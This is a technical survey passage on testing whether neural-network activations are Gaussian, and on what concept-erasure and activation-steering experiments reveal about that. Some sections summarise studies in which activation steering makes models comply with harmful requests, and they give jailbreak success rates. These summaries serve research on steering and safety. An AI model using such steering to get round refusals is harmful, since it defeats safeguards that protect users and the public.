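*A Normality Test for High-dimensional Data based on a Nearest Neighbor Approach* (2019) describes two ways to extend the Shapiro–Wilk test to vectors. Royston's method combines the results for all coordinates, so it detects the coin example no better than chance. Fattorini's method searches for the projection that looks least Gaussian. With at most $d+1$ samples in $d$ dimensions, some projection almost always splits even an exactly Gaussian sample into two tight clusters, so the search can find structure that is only noise. A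 probe trained on a small sample has the same problem, so it should be tested on texts outside its training data.

### Mardia's tests and the Henze–Zirkler test

Mardia's tests extend skewness and kurtosis to $d$ coordinates. They first whiten the sample, $y_i = S^{-1/2}(x_i-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ and $S$ are the sample mean and covariance, and then compute

$$b_1 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i^\top y_j)^3, \qquad b_2 = \frac1n\sum_i\|y_i\|^4 .$$

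Chen and Genton (2020), in *Are You All Normal?*, give the distributions of both statistics for large Gaussian samples:

$$\frac{n\,b_1}{6} \sim \chi^2_{d(d+1)(d+2)/6}, \qquad \frac{b_2 - d(d+2)}{\sqrt{8d(d+2)/n}} \sim N(0,1).$$

The statistic $b_1$ combines all the third moments, so the degrees of freedom equal the number of distinct products of three coordinates. The kurtosis $b_2$ depends only on the lengths of the whitened vectors.

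Each of Mardia's tests misses some departures from normality that the other can detect. The table gives the values that $b_1$ and $b_2$ approach as the sample grows, with the Gaussian values in brackets.

| Distribution | Skewness $b_1$ | Kurtosis $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coin example, two coordinates | 0 (0) | 12 (8) |
| Three coordinates with a positive product | 1.55 (0) | 15 (15) |
| Multivariate $t$, 5 degrees of freedom, two coordinates | 0 (0) | 24 (8) |

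Ebner and Henze point out that the population skewness is zero for every elliptical distribution whose third moments exist. A skewness test is therefore a poor way to look for heavy tails.

Checks that compare only lengths have the same gap as the kurtosis test. If data are Gaussian, their squared whitened lengths approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. *Semantic Volume* (2025) checked language model embeddings this way after reducing their dimension. By its measure of agreement, 90.5% of the query embeddings and 71.4% of the response embeddings were highly Gaussian. The three coordinates with a positive product would also pass this check, because their squared lengths follow exactly a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

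The Henze–Zirkler test can in principle detect every departure. It uses the characteristic function $\Psi(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{it^\top X}]$, which determines the whole distribution, and measures how far the whitened sample's version $\Psi_n$ is from the Gaussian one:

$$n\int\left|\Psi_n(t) - e^{-\|t\|^2/2}\right|^2 w_\beta(t)\,dt .$$

The weight $w_\beta$ is a Gaussian density with standard deviation $\beta$, so the comparison is mostly limited to small $t$. For a fixed $\beta$, the probability of rejecting any given non-Gaussian distribution approaches 1 as the sample grows. For Gaussian data, the statistic has the distribution of a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, which has no simple formula. *Methods for Assessing Distributional Assumptions in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analysis* (2026) warns that the usual p-values can be unreliable when the tested vectors are themselves estimates,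 and uses simulated samples instead.

### What goes wrong in high dimensions

Whitening requires an invertible covariance matrix, and therefore at least $d+1$ samples, which is 129 for an attention head in Llama-2 and 4,097 for its residual stream. But $d+1$ samples are too few to test normality, because whitening then turns every data set into the same shape, a set of points all equally far from one another. Ebner and Henze require a genuine test to give the same result after any invertible affine map, such as a rotation. Any such test therefore gives the same result for every data set of $d+1$ samples, Gaussian or not.

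Even much larger samples can give misleading results. At $d=128$, Mardia's skewness test has 357,760 degrees of freedom, and at $d=4{,}096$ it has about 11.5 billion. The kurtosis test has only one statistic to calibrate, but its large-sample formula is inaccurate too. For Gaussian data, the exact mean of $b_2$ is $d(d+2)(n-1)/(n+1)$, slightly below the formula's $d(d+2)$. With 1,000 samples and 128 coordinates, the difference is nearly three times the formula's standard error, so the test would reject exactly Gaussian data about 85% of the time.

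The Henze–Zirkler test has the opposite problem, since it can miss departures from normality in high dimensions. Its statistic can be computed from the terms $e^{-\beta^2\|y_i-y_j\|^2/2}$ for all pairs of whitened points. In 128 dimensions the squared distance between two points is typically about 256, so almost all of these terms are negligible. With 10,000 Gaussian samples and the standard choice of $\beta$, the statistic differs from 1 only around the 17th decimal place, which is too small a difference for double-precision arithmetic to represent. A non-Gaussian sample gives a different value only if some of its points are unusually close together. The guarantee that the test detects every departure given enough samples is therefore of little use for a whole 128-dimensional attention head.

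The best safeguard is to run the same test on simulated Gaussian data with the same sample size and dimension as the real data, because a control that differs in either is uninformative. *Beyond FVD* (2024) included a simulated Gaussian control when it tested a video network's features on 11 data sets. Mardia's tests and the Henze–Zirkler test rejected normality for every data set but not for a simulated Gaussian with 100 features.

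### Why random projections look Gaussian

Testing a few random projections avoids inverting a covariance matrix. But in 1984 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that when the points in a high-dimensional data set have nearly equal lengths and most pairs are nearly perpendicular, most projections are nearly Gaussian, even if the data themselves are far from Gaussian.

Random projections tend to hide clusters and sparse features, but they can reveal heavy tails that come from varying vector lengths. The projection $u^\top x$ of a fixed vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ onto a random unit vector $u$ is a sum of many small terms, so it is nearly Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance $\|x\|^2/d$. If the data vectors are perpendicular, their projections onto the same $u$ are nearly independent, so a histogram over many vectors of similar length is close to a bell curve. If the lengths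 vary a lot, the histogram is a mixture of bell curves with different widths, which has heavy tails.

Suppose activations in 4,096 dimensions form two equally common clusters, centred at $+10$ and $-10$ along a probe's direction, with standard Gaussian noise in every direction. The probe's scores then have two peaks, 20 noise standard deviations apart, and a few dozen texts would be enough to see them. A random direction typically has a component of about 1/64 along the probe's direction, so the two centres are at about $\pm0.16$ along it. The excess kurtosis along that random direction is about $-0.001$, and we would need about 74 million independent activations for this value to be two standard errors from zero.

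*A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) tested random projections of image features from the networks Inception and CLIP for normality. It found that Inception's features were not Gaussian and that CLIP's came closer. A rejection on a random projection is strong evidence against joint normality, but CLIP's better result is much weaker evidence for it, because CLIP's features might still be far from Gaussian along the directions that separate kinds of images.

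### Large samples, dependent tokens and repeated tests

With large samples, a test can reject normality because of departures too small to matter in practice. Suppose the activations of a head with 128 coordinates are Gaussian, except that each activation vector is multiplied by a random factor with a standard deviation of 2%. With 10,000 samples, Mardia's kurtosis statistic would typically be about 6 standard errors above its Gaussian value, so the test would overwhelmingly reject normality. But the share of scores more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean would change only from 5% to 4.999%.

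Most tests also assume that samples are independent, which tokens from the same text are not. Chen and Genton studied a similar dependence between measurements at neighbouring places. In their simulations, it made tests based on skewness and kurtosis reject Gaussian data far too often.

Suppose a coordinate is exactly Gaussian and its values at any two tokens in the same text have a correlation of 0.3. In a sample of 1,000 texts with 1,000 tokens each, the variance of the sample skewness is 28 times as large as for independent tokens, and the variance of the sample kurtosis is 9 times as large. The Jarque–Bera test would wrongly reject normality about four times in five. Taking one token from each text avoids this problem, as Singh and colleagues did with the last token of each sentence.

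Running many tests produces false rejections even when each test is correct. Testing 4,096 Gaussian coordinates at the 5% level gives about 205 rejections on average. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.000012.

### Tests on language models

In *RDQ*, a July 2026 paper on storing models in fewer bits, Prateek Singh used a KS test to check whether the activations in each layer of Llama-3-8B were Gaussian. Singh ran the model on Wikipedia text, skipped the first eight tokens of each sequence and marked a layer as non-Gaussian if its p-value was 0.05 or lower. The paper reports that 27 of 32 layers (84%) failed, but it lists six that passed (1, 7, 20, 26, 28 and 30), which would leave 26 failures (81%).

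The larger problem is that the paper does not specify which residual-stream values each test used, how many it used, or whether the mean and variance were fitted. The calibration text contains up to 32 sequences of 512 tokens. Pooling all coordinates of all remaining tokens would give as many as 66 million values, and a layer would then pass only if its distribution function stayed within about 0.0002 of a Gaussian's. Six layers are unlikely to be that close, so the tests probably used far fewer values. With 1,024 values, the limit would be about 0.04, and a layer could pass despite a substantial departure from normality. If the tests pooled values over coordinates, their results would also be weak evidence about any probe's scores, because pooling can create or hide such departures.

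Even so, chance cannot explain the overall result, because only one or two of 32 Gaussian layers should fail the test on average. The results for individual layers are less certain. Layer 23, the paper's main example of a non-Gaussian layer, has two peaks, but its p-value of 0.003 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, came closer to testing what the theorems assume, because they examined activations within each class. They grouped texts by label, such as the topic of a news story, and measured residual-stream coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B. They used an effect size rather than a p-value, calling a coordinate practically normal if its KS distance $D$ was at most 0.1. More than 99.8% of coordinates met this threshold on four data sets, and 91.3% did on the fifth.

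A limit of 0.1 is too loose for many guarantees. If the Gaussian formula gives a failure rate of 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 15%. The earlier mixture, in which 1% of texts have ten times the usual standard deviation, has a $D$ of only 0.079, so it would count as practically normal despite an excess kurtosis of 73.5. The coordinates in Llama are much less extreme on average, with a mean excess kurtosis between 0.2 and 1.0, but a few of them could still have very heavy tails.

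Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, decided against normality tests for BERT because they had 224,970 activations, enough for a test to reject normality over a minor departure. Their concern was justified, since a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on that many activations rejects normality when the gap between the observed and Gaussian cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.003. They instead plotted quantiles for 11 of the 768 coordinates, which matched a Gaussian well, and reported the skewness and kurtosis of all 768.

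The moments show clearer departures from normality than the plots do. The average skewness was 0.006, but its standard deviation across coordinates was 0.59, so many coordinates are clearly skewed, in opposite directions that cancel in the average. With a skewness of 0.59, a tail that would hold 5% of values under a normal distribution holds roughly 3% or 7%, depending on the side. Wang and colleagues also conjectured that the coordinates are approximately independent, because the covariances between them were small. But small covariances do not imply independence, since the variables in the coin example are dependent even though their covariance is exactly zero.

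### Tests on image classifiers

In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) modelled an image classifier's features as Gaussian within each class, with independent coordinates, in order to detect unusual images. They applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to each coordinate within each class, and the second-to-last layer sometimes failed. They decided against a multivariate test, which would have been difficult in any case because, as they note, the covariance matrix of hidden layers often has no inverse. But tests on single coordinates cannot check whether the coordinates are independent, as the model assumes.

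*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) applies the Henze–Zirkler test, a multivariate test of normality, to a network with ten outputs, one for each handwritten digit. The network's weights were random, so the same image gave a different output vector on each draw. With 3,000 draws per image, the test rejected normality for every image. The test works well in ten dimensions with this many samples. However, the randomness came from the weights rather than the choice of image, so the result does not directly apply to theorems about how activations vary across inputs.

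They also applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to the output for the correct digit, using 5,000 values for each class. Every class failed, with p-values below 0.00005, but the statistic $W$ ranged from 0.983 to 0.9984. If skewness were the only departure from normality, the highest $W$ would correspond to a skewness of about 0.17, which would change a 5% tail to about 5.5% or 4.5%. The lowest $W$ would correspond to a skewness of about 0.55 and a tail of 6.6% or 3.4%. These effect sizes suggest that the Gaussian formula might be good enough for some classes, even though all of them failed the test.

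Hartigan's dip test, a separate test, found no evidence of more than one peak in any single output. But when Raina and Schmah divided each image's ten-dimensional outputs into two clusters, most images appeared to have several peaks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because dividing data into two clusters always reduces the variance within them, even if the data have only one peak. For example, splitting a one-dimensional Gaussian at its mean reduces that variance by 64%.

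### Choosing what to test

The right test depends on what the proof uses. The table applies this to the guarantees from earlier sections.

| Guarantee | What the proof assumes is Gaussian | What a test can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| No linear predictor beats a constant guess after LEACE | Nothing | Nothing, since normality is irrelevant |
| RADIANT's stated probability | The edited scores of the activations that a head's probe flags | A direct comparison of one tail |
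| No classifier makes fewer errors than linear discriminant analysis | The joint distribution within each class, with equal covariances | One non-Gaussian projection refutes the assumption |
| No classifier of any kind can find the concept after LEACE | The joint distribution within each class, with equal covariances | One non-Gaussian projection refutes the assumption |
| A regression slope equals the average gradient (Stein's lemma) | The joint distribution of all activations pooled | One non-Gaussian projection refutes the assumption |

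Rejecting joint normality does not show that the conclusion of a guarantee that assumes it is badly wrong, and no test can confirm joint normality in thousands of dimensions. Guarantees about a single score are much easier to check. The scores can all come from one projection, so there is no need to invert a large covariance matrix or correct for thousands of tests.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested the projection it used. It trained a probe for a model's decisions, took the layer where the probe worked best, and used Hartigan's dip test to check the scores for two peaks. It then compared the fit of one Gaussian with that of a mixture of two. Using both is sensible because a mixture can fit better than one Gaussian even when the scores have a single peak with a long tail.

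Checking RADIANT's stated probability requires directly counting the share of edited activations that cross the boundary, as described earlier, because a test for two peaks does not measure a failure rate. The count should use activations that the method would edit during use, from texts not used to fit the probe or the edit. A useful report would give the difference between this share and the stated probability in percentage points, with a confidence interval, and the tolerance should be set before looking at the data.

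Ebner and Henze describe a general test that also starts from a tolerance. Its null hypothesis is that the distribution is at least a distance $\Delta_0$ from every Gaussian, so rejecting it is evidence that the distribution is within $\Delta_0$ of some Gaussian. More data therefore make it easier to confirm a good approximation, rather than easier to reject it as in an ordinary test. Choosing $\Delta_0$ is difficult because a distance between characteristic functions does not translate into a failure rate.

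The right tolerance also depends on the margin. For the mixture with 1% of wide values, the Gaussian formula overstates the failure rate at 1.64 standard deviations. At five standard deviations, it understates the rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, but the true rate is thousands of times the stated one. An error that small would be hard to detect with a KS test, whose limit falls to 0.0025 only with about 300,000 independent values. Confirming the Gaussian rate of 1 in 3.5 million directly would take more than 10 million independent texts, even if none of them failed.

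## Experiments that edit activations: what erasure leaves behind and where steering fails

Researchers can also examine the Gaussian assumption by editing activations and measuring the effects. They train new classifiers after erasure to see whether the concept is still recoverable, and they look at the text the model generates after steering.

A nonlinear classifier may still detect toxicity after LEACE for several reasons. The class covariances may differ, which can happen even if both classes are Gaussian. If the means and covariances match, higher moments may still differ, but only if at least one class is non-Gaussian. The classifier may also exploit a related label, such as the topic of the text, or errors in the estimates used to compute the eraser.

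### What a nonlinear probe recovers after LEACE

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested erasure in 119 settings, 80 of which use image embeddings. The other 39 cover 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and three concepts: whether an answer is sycophantic, the gender of the person in a biography, and whether a response is safe. For each language model and concept, they fitted the erasers on 7,200 activations from the middle layer. They then trained a small neural network to predict the concept from the edited activations and tested the network on 2,400 others.

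They first applied LEACE, then a covariance step that deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most, and finally their own method, MANCE, which removes as much of the remaining class information as it can. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 13 models.

| Concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After the covariance step | After MANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
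| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

After LEACE, the probe beat a majority-class guess by 13 to 22 points. If the classes were Gaussian with equal covariances, it should have done no better than that guess, so at least one of those two assumptions is badly wrong in these models.

For sycophancy, deleting two directions removed nearly all the information the probe could use. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 55.1%, the majority share. Deleting a direction removes every kind of difference along it, so this result does not show that the classes differed only in their covariances, as Gaussian classes with equal means would. Suppose one coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which answer the user favours, another is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which answer the model gives, and an answer is sycophantic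 when the two agree. Both class means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. The correlation between the coordinates is 1 in one class and $-1$ in the other, and the two directions in which the covariances differ most span the whole plane. Deleting them removes all information about the label, even though the activations form four separate points and are far from Gaussian.

After the covariance step, gender and safety could still be predicted 14.8 and 11.5 points more accurately than by a majority guess. Avitan and colleagues attribute this remaining accuracy to structure beyond the covariance and describe the other directions of covariance difference as noise. However, two covariance matrices in thousands of dimensions can differ in every direction. In the earlier example, 128 independent coordinates had variance 1 in one class and 4 in the other. After two of them are deleted, a threshold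 on the activation's length still makes fewer than one error in a million. The remaining accuracy could therefore come from covariances, from higher moments or from both. Comparing the neural network with a classifier that uses only the class means and covariances could help distinguish these, but 7,200 activations are too few to estimate two covariance matrices of this size well.

Accuracies near the majority share can also understate how much information remains. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy after LEACE, exactly the majority share, but with 60.6% after the covariance step. Deleting directions cannot add information about gender, so the earlier probe must have missed some that was still there.

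This matters for the last column of the table. MANCE runs for 60 rounds. Avitan and colleagues consider only the rounds that did little damage to a control task, such as predicting the profession, and report the one in which the probe's test accuracy was closest to that of a majority guess. This choice favours rounds in which the probe happened to fail. The evaluation probe was also weaker than the network that guided the erasure, with 128 hidden units instead of 512 and a quarter of the training steps. In the image settings, each test set had only 300 images, so a probe's accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, yet the paper counts a concept as erased when accuracy is within 0.5 points of a majority guess.

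### Erasure along local directions

In each round, MANCE uses a neural network trained to detect the concept to compute which small change to each activation would most affect the network's prediction. It keeps only the part of that change along directions in which nearby unedited activations vary, giving more weight to directions in which they vary more. It then moves the activation by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. Every eight rounds, it trains a new network on the edited activations, because removing the easiest signal can expose others.

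Without the restriction to local directions, the same procedure left 6 to 10 points of leakage, and in many settings it damaged the control task beyond the permitted limit. Avitan and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that edits should stay on it. However, the restriction may not explain the whole difference, because the unrestricted version also used one step size for all activations, while MANCE adapts the step to each neighbourhood.

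A low dimension would be compatible with normality. The sycophancy activations had an estimated 34 to 53 dimensions, and a Gaussian with nearly all its variance in about 50 directions could give a similar figure. The best direction for changing the concept also varied across activation space, but this happens with Gaussian classes too if their covariances differ, because the boundary between them is then curved.

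### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to make the entire class distributions equal instead of only their means or covariances. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection after which the classes are as similar as possible. It measures similarity by the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y), \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

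where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one class, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the other. The discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The function $k$ has the shape of a bell curve, but the method does not assume that activations do. In the example with the coin and the Gaussian, where the means and variances match, the squared discrepancy at $\sigma = 1$ is 0.044.

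The user chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps. The table shows the results of hiding gender in BERT's vectors for short biographies, with LEACE applied before LEOPARD. Both columns give the percentage accuracy of nonlinear classifiers.

| Dimensions kept | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Majority guess | 53.5 | 33.5 |

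If the classes were Gaussian with equal covariances, removing one dimension, as LEACE does, would be enough to hide gender. LEOPARD discarded 618 dimensions to bring the gender classifier within 2.4 points of a majority guess. Discarding another 100 brought it only 1.8 points closer and lowered accuracy on profession by 11.4 points. Information about gender therefore seems to be spread over much of the space. Gaussian classes whose covariances differ in hundreds of directions would produce a similar trade-off, so the result is evidence against equal covariances but not against normality. Some of the lost accuracy on profession is unavoidable, because some professions employ far more women than men, and hiding gender therefore hides some information about profession.

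Nonlinear maps sometimes erase a concept better than an orthogonal projection does. On tweets, LEOPARD's orthogonal projection kept 15 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the writer's dialect, which the dataset uses as a proxy for race, with 57.2% accuracy. Two older methods that use nonlinear maps reduced this to 53.7%, close to chance (50%), and lost less accuracy on sentiment.

A small measured discrepancy does not prove that the distributions match. Saillenfest and Lemberger average five versions of $k$, with widths from an eighth of the typical distance between activations to twice that distance. For two activations at the typical distance, the narrowest version equals $e^{-32}$, or about $10^{-14}$, so it can detect fine differences in shape only if some activations are unusually close together. The Henze–Zirkler test has the same limitation in high dimensions.

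In the four-point example, a projection could keep one of the two coordinates, because each is $+1$ half the time in both classes. If it keeps the coordinate for the model's answer, no classifier can detect sycophancy from that coordinate alone. But anyone who also knows which answer the user favours can recover the label exactly.

### Leaks that Gaussian activations would not prevent

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that leaks of this kind are unavoidable when the hidden concept is associated with a task that the activations must remain useful for. The experiments use image embeddings, but the proof covers any activations. In the paper's main example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung,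 compared with 11% of those without.

Suppose a linear score is higher by $d$ on average when the lung has collapsed, whether or not there is a tube. LEACE makes the average score the same for images with and without a tube. Since the images with a tube include many more collapsed lungs, this is possible only if, for the same diagnosis, images with a tube score lower by

$$(0.88 - 0.11)\,d = 0.77\,d .$$

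Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore learn something about the tube from the score. The argument uses only averages, so it applies whether or not the activations are Gaussian. He and colleagues also prove a version for perfect erasure. If the edited embedding alone contains no information about the tube but still contains some about the lung, it must reveal something about the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis.

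They tested this on embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network for chest X-rays. Among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker ranked a random image with a tube above a random image without one 87% of the time before erasure and 77% of the time after LEACE. LEACE also hurt performance on the task. A linear probe ranked images of a collapsed lung with a tube above images with neither 95% of the time before erasure and 61% of the time after.

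Estimation error caused a further leak on unseen data. On the images that He and colleagues used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On unseen faces, linear attackers reached 0.54 to 0.55. The size of this leak depends on the number of coordinates $d$ and the number of fitting examples $n$. For two equally common classes that were originally far apart, the gap that remains between the class means is about

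$$2\sqrt{d/n}$$

within-class standard deviations, even if the covariance is known exactly. The embeddings of faces have 768 coordinates, and each eraser used about 93,000 images, which gives a gap of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.55.

With 4,096 coordinates and 7,200 texts, the gap between the class means would be 1.5 standard deviations, so a linear classifier trained on plenty of separate data could be right 77% of the time. This would be true even if both classes were exactly Gaussian with equal covariances. Avitan and colleagues were unlikely to find this kind of leak because they trained their probes on the same texts as their erasers, and LEACE makes the class means match exactly on those texts.

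He and colleagues fitted erasers on the same X-ray embeddings that they then attacked, to separate the effect of the task from estimation error. After LEACE, a linear attacker given the diagnosis still had an AUROC of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. After TC-LEACE, a variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis, the attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483, no better than chance. On unseen images, the same type of attacker reached 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after TC-LEACE, so the linear leak after TC-LEACE came from estimation error.

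The strongest attackers, which could be nonlinear, scored about 0.77 after either eraser. This part of the leak could come from differences in covariance or in higher moments, and the experiments do not separate the two. TC-LEACE is still the better choice for this task, because the linear probe for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.865 after TC-LEACE, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.907 before erasure.

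He and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts each embedding according to its own label. This made the tube easier to detect than in the unedited embeddings, raising the AUROC of nonlinear attackers given the diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142. QLEACE also backfired because its edits depend on the label.

### Clusters against a single shift

Experiments with clusters seem to bear more directly on the shape of the distribution, because a Gaussian has only one peak. Abdullaev and colleagues tried to make seven models comply with harmful requests, using either a single shift or CHaRS, which blends separate shifts for different clusters. They computed the shifts from 416 harmful and 512 harmless prompts and tested them on 104 other harmful prompts. CHaRS succeeded on more prompts than the single shift in every model. The gain ranged from one prompt in Qwen2.5-14B (94.2% to 95.2%) to seven in Gemma2-9B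 (91.3% to 98.1%).

Some of this gain may come from tuning. The success rate showed no clear trend as the number of clusters grew, and the published figures appear to use the number that worked best for each model on the test prompts. A single shift has no cluster count to tune. In Qwen2.5-7B, CHaRS beat the single shift by four prompts, which is small compared with how much a cruder method's results varied with the number of clusters. That method, which matches each cluster to its nearest neighbour, succeeded 76.9% of the time with five clusters and 94.2% with seven, against 91.3% for the single shift.

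Clusters can also help when both classes are Gaussian. In an earlier example, toxic activations had mean 3 and variance 4, non-toxic ones had mean 0 and variance 1, and the best map was $(x-3)/2$. A clustering algorithm that splits each class in two puts the toxic centres at 1.4 and 4.6 and the non-toxic centres at $-0.8$ and $0.8$. Matching low with low and high with high gives shifts of $-2.2$ and $-3.8$. The best map moves the two toxic centres by the same amounts, whereas a single shift moves every activation by $-3$. CHaRS could therefore beat a single shift just because the variances differ. It would have to beat an affine map that matches the class covariances before we could conclude that clusters matter.

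The toxicity experiments come closer to this, because they compare CHaRS with an affine map called Linear-AcT. In Llama3-8B, an automatic classifier labelled 4.8% of continuations toxic without steering, 1.9% with Linear-AcT and 1.2% with CHaRS. But the model's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 9.17 without steering to 9.32 with Linear-AcT and 9.85 with CHaRS. The other two models show the same pattern. CHaRS may have steered more strongly, so a comparison at equal perplexity would be more informative.

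CHaRS also blends the shifts so heavily that it can make little use of sharp separation between clusters. It sets the width of its kernel to the median distance to the cluster centres, so a cluster at that distance gets about 61% of the weight of one at distance zero. In the earlier example of well-separated clusters in 4,096 dimensions, an activation is about 19 from its own centre and 90 from the others. With 15 equally common clusters, its own cluster would get about 10% of the weight, compared with 7% if all clusters counted equally, so the map would be close to a single shift with a small correction.

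Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own variances but saw no improvement, and they suggest that they had too little data. With 15 clusters, each would contain about 28 harmful prompts on average, so this result is weak evidence that the variances are equal.

### Collateral damage and the length of activations

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, who are a different group from the one behind RADIANT, tried to limit the side effects of steering. They define the damage from moving an activation $h$ to $x$ as

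$$(x-h)^\top M (x-h), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{ref}}\,h_{\text{ref}}^\top],$$

where $h_{\text{ref}}$ is a randomly drawn ordinary activation. A change therefore costs more in directions where ordinary activations tend to be large. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length and requires a chosen cosine similarity with the steering direction. Many vectors meet both conditions, and COAST moves among them in small steps to reduce the damage.

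In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between this damage and accuracy was below $-0.9$ on each of six general tests, across two steering methods at various strengths. Stronger steering moves activations further and also lowers accuracy, so the unweighted squared distance $\|x-h\|^2$ would probably correlate strongly with accuracy too. The correlation alone therefore does not show that the weights in $M$ matter.

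Comparing COAST with Slerp is a better test of the weights, because Slerp rotates the activation towards the steering direction by the shortest route, as COAST does when all directions have equal weight. The table gives the jailbreak success rate and the accuracy on the general tests, both as percentages averaged over steering strengths.

| Model | Jailbreaks, Slerp | Jailbreaks, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
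|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. COAST does much better than simply adding a steering vector, with accuracy up to 20 points higher at the same jailbreak rate. Slerp performs almost as well as COAST, so most of this advantage probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed.

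Length plausibly matters because a longer residual stream weakens later layers' influence on the output. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation itself makes the result 41% longer, while the lengths of last-token activations in ordinary text often vary by only a few per cent. Later layers normalise the stream before processing it, so the extra length does not directly affect their input, but it does make their contributions smaller relative to the stream. This would happen whether or not activations are Gaussian.

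Even a large advantage over Slerp would be evidence only against treating all directions alike. It would not show that activations are non-Gaussian, because a Gaussian can have different variances in different directions. Nguyen and colleagues also do not subtract the mean when computing $M$, so it is not a covariance matrix. For the earlier Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction and a mean vector of length 192, $M$ gives the direction of the mean nearly 37,000 times the weight of any perpendicular direction.

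The weights are also the opposite of what a Gaussian density would suggest. Suppose activations are centred on zero, with standard deviation 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A step of length 1 along the wide direction leaves the activation looking ordinary, but COAST penalises it 100 times as heavily as the same step along the narrow direction, on the grounds that the model uses the features there more. MANCE does the reverse and favours steps in directions where nearby activations vary a lot. Both papers report better results than simpler methods, so their success is poor evidence for any particular account of the distribution, although the two methods have different aims and each could be right for its own.

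### Other reasons why steering fails

Steering can fail even if activations are exactly Gaussian, partly because later layers respond nonlinearly. Suppose steering lowers a coordinate with a standard Gaussian distribution, and a later layer passes it through a unit that sets negative values to zero. The unit's average output is 0.40 without steering, 0.08 after a shift of one standard deviation and 0.01 after a shift of two, so doubling the shift adds little. The gradient predictions of Guo and colleagues likewise held only for small steps.

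The steering direction may also be poor. Suppose two Gaussian classes have variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates and means four standard deviations apart. A difference of means estimated from 416 prompts in one class and 512 in the other would typically point about 47 degrees away from the true one. The error would be smaller if the total variance were lower and mostly confined to fewer directions, as may be the case in real models. Even the true difference of means may not be the best direction for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker found for sentiment.

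Excessive strength damages the text in other ways. In Gemma-2-9B, plain addition reached a jailbreak rate of 30% to 40% only at strengths that lowered accuracy on the general tests by 10 to 20 points. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most token probabilities rise and then fall as strength increases, and their proof does not assume Gaussian activations. A failure at high strength is therefore not evidence that activations are non-Gaussian, and a more complicated method's advantage over plain addition may disappear once both run at a suitable strength.

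### A Gaussian prediction and an observed frequency

None of these five papers gives a guarantee that an edit will succeed with a stated probability, so none compares such a guarantee with an observed failure rate. RADIANT gives one, but has no published count of failures. The X-ray and face experiments come closest to such a comparison, because He and colleagues used a Gaussian formula to predict how erasure would change an AUROC, which is itself a probability.

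They assume that a linear probe's scores for the task are Gaussian with the same variance in all four combinations of task and hidden concept. Let $\Delta$ be the number of standard deviations between the average scores for the two task classes, and let $\beta$ be the difference in how common the task's positive class is with and without the hidden concept (0.77 for X-rays). When $\Delta$ is the same with and without the concept, the probability that a positive example with the concept outranks a negative example without it is

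$$\Phi\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

after LEACE. For $\Delta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.77$, this is 63%, compared with 92% if the concept did not affect the score.

For images of faces, He and colleagues applied the formulas to 85 pairs of attributes and four image networks. They predicted how much AUROC the probe would lose because of pairs of images that differ in the hidden attribute. The average loss was 0.011 to 0.014. Predictions from measurements taken before erasure were off by about 0.003 on average and accounted for 92% to 96% of the variance between attribute pairs.

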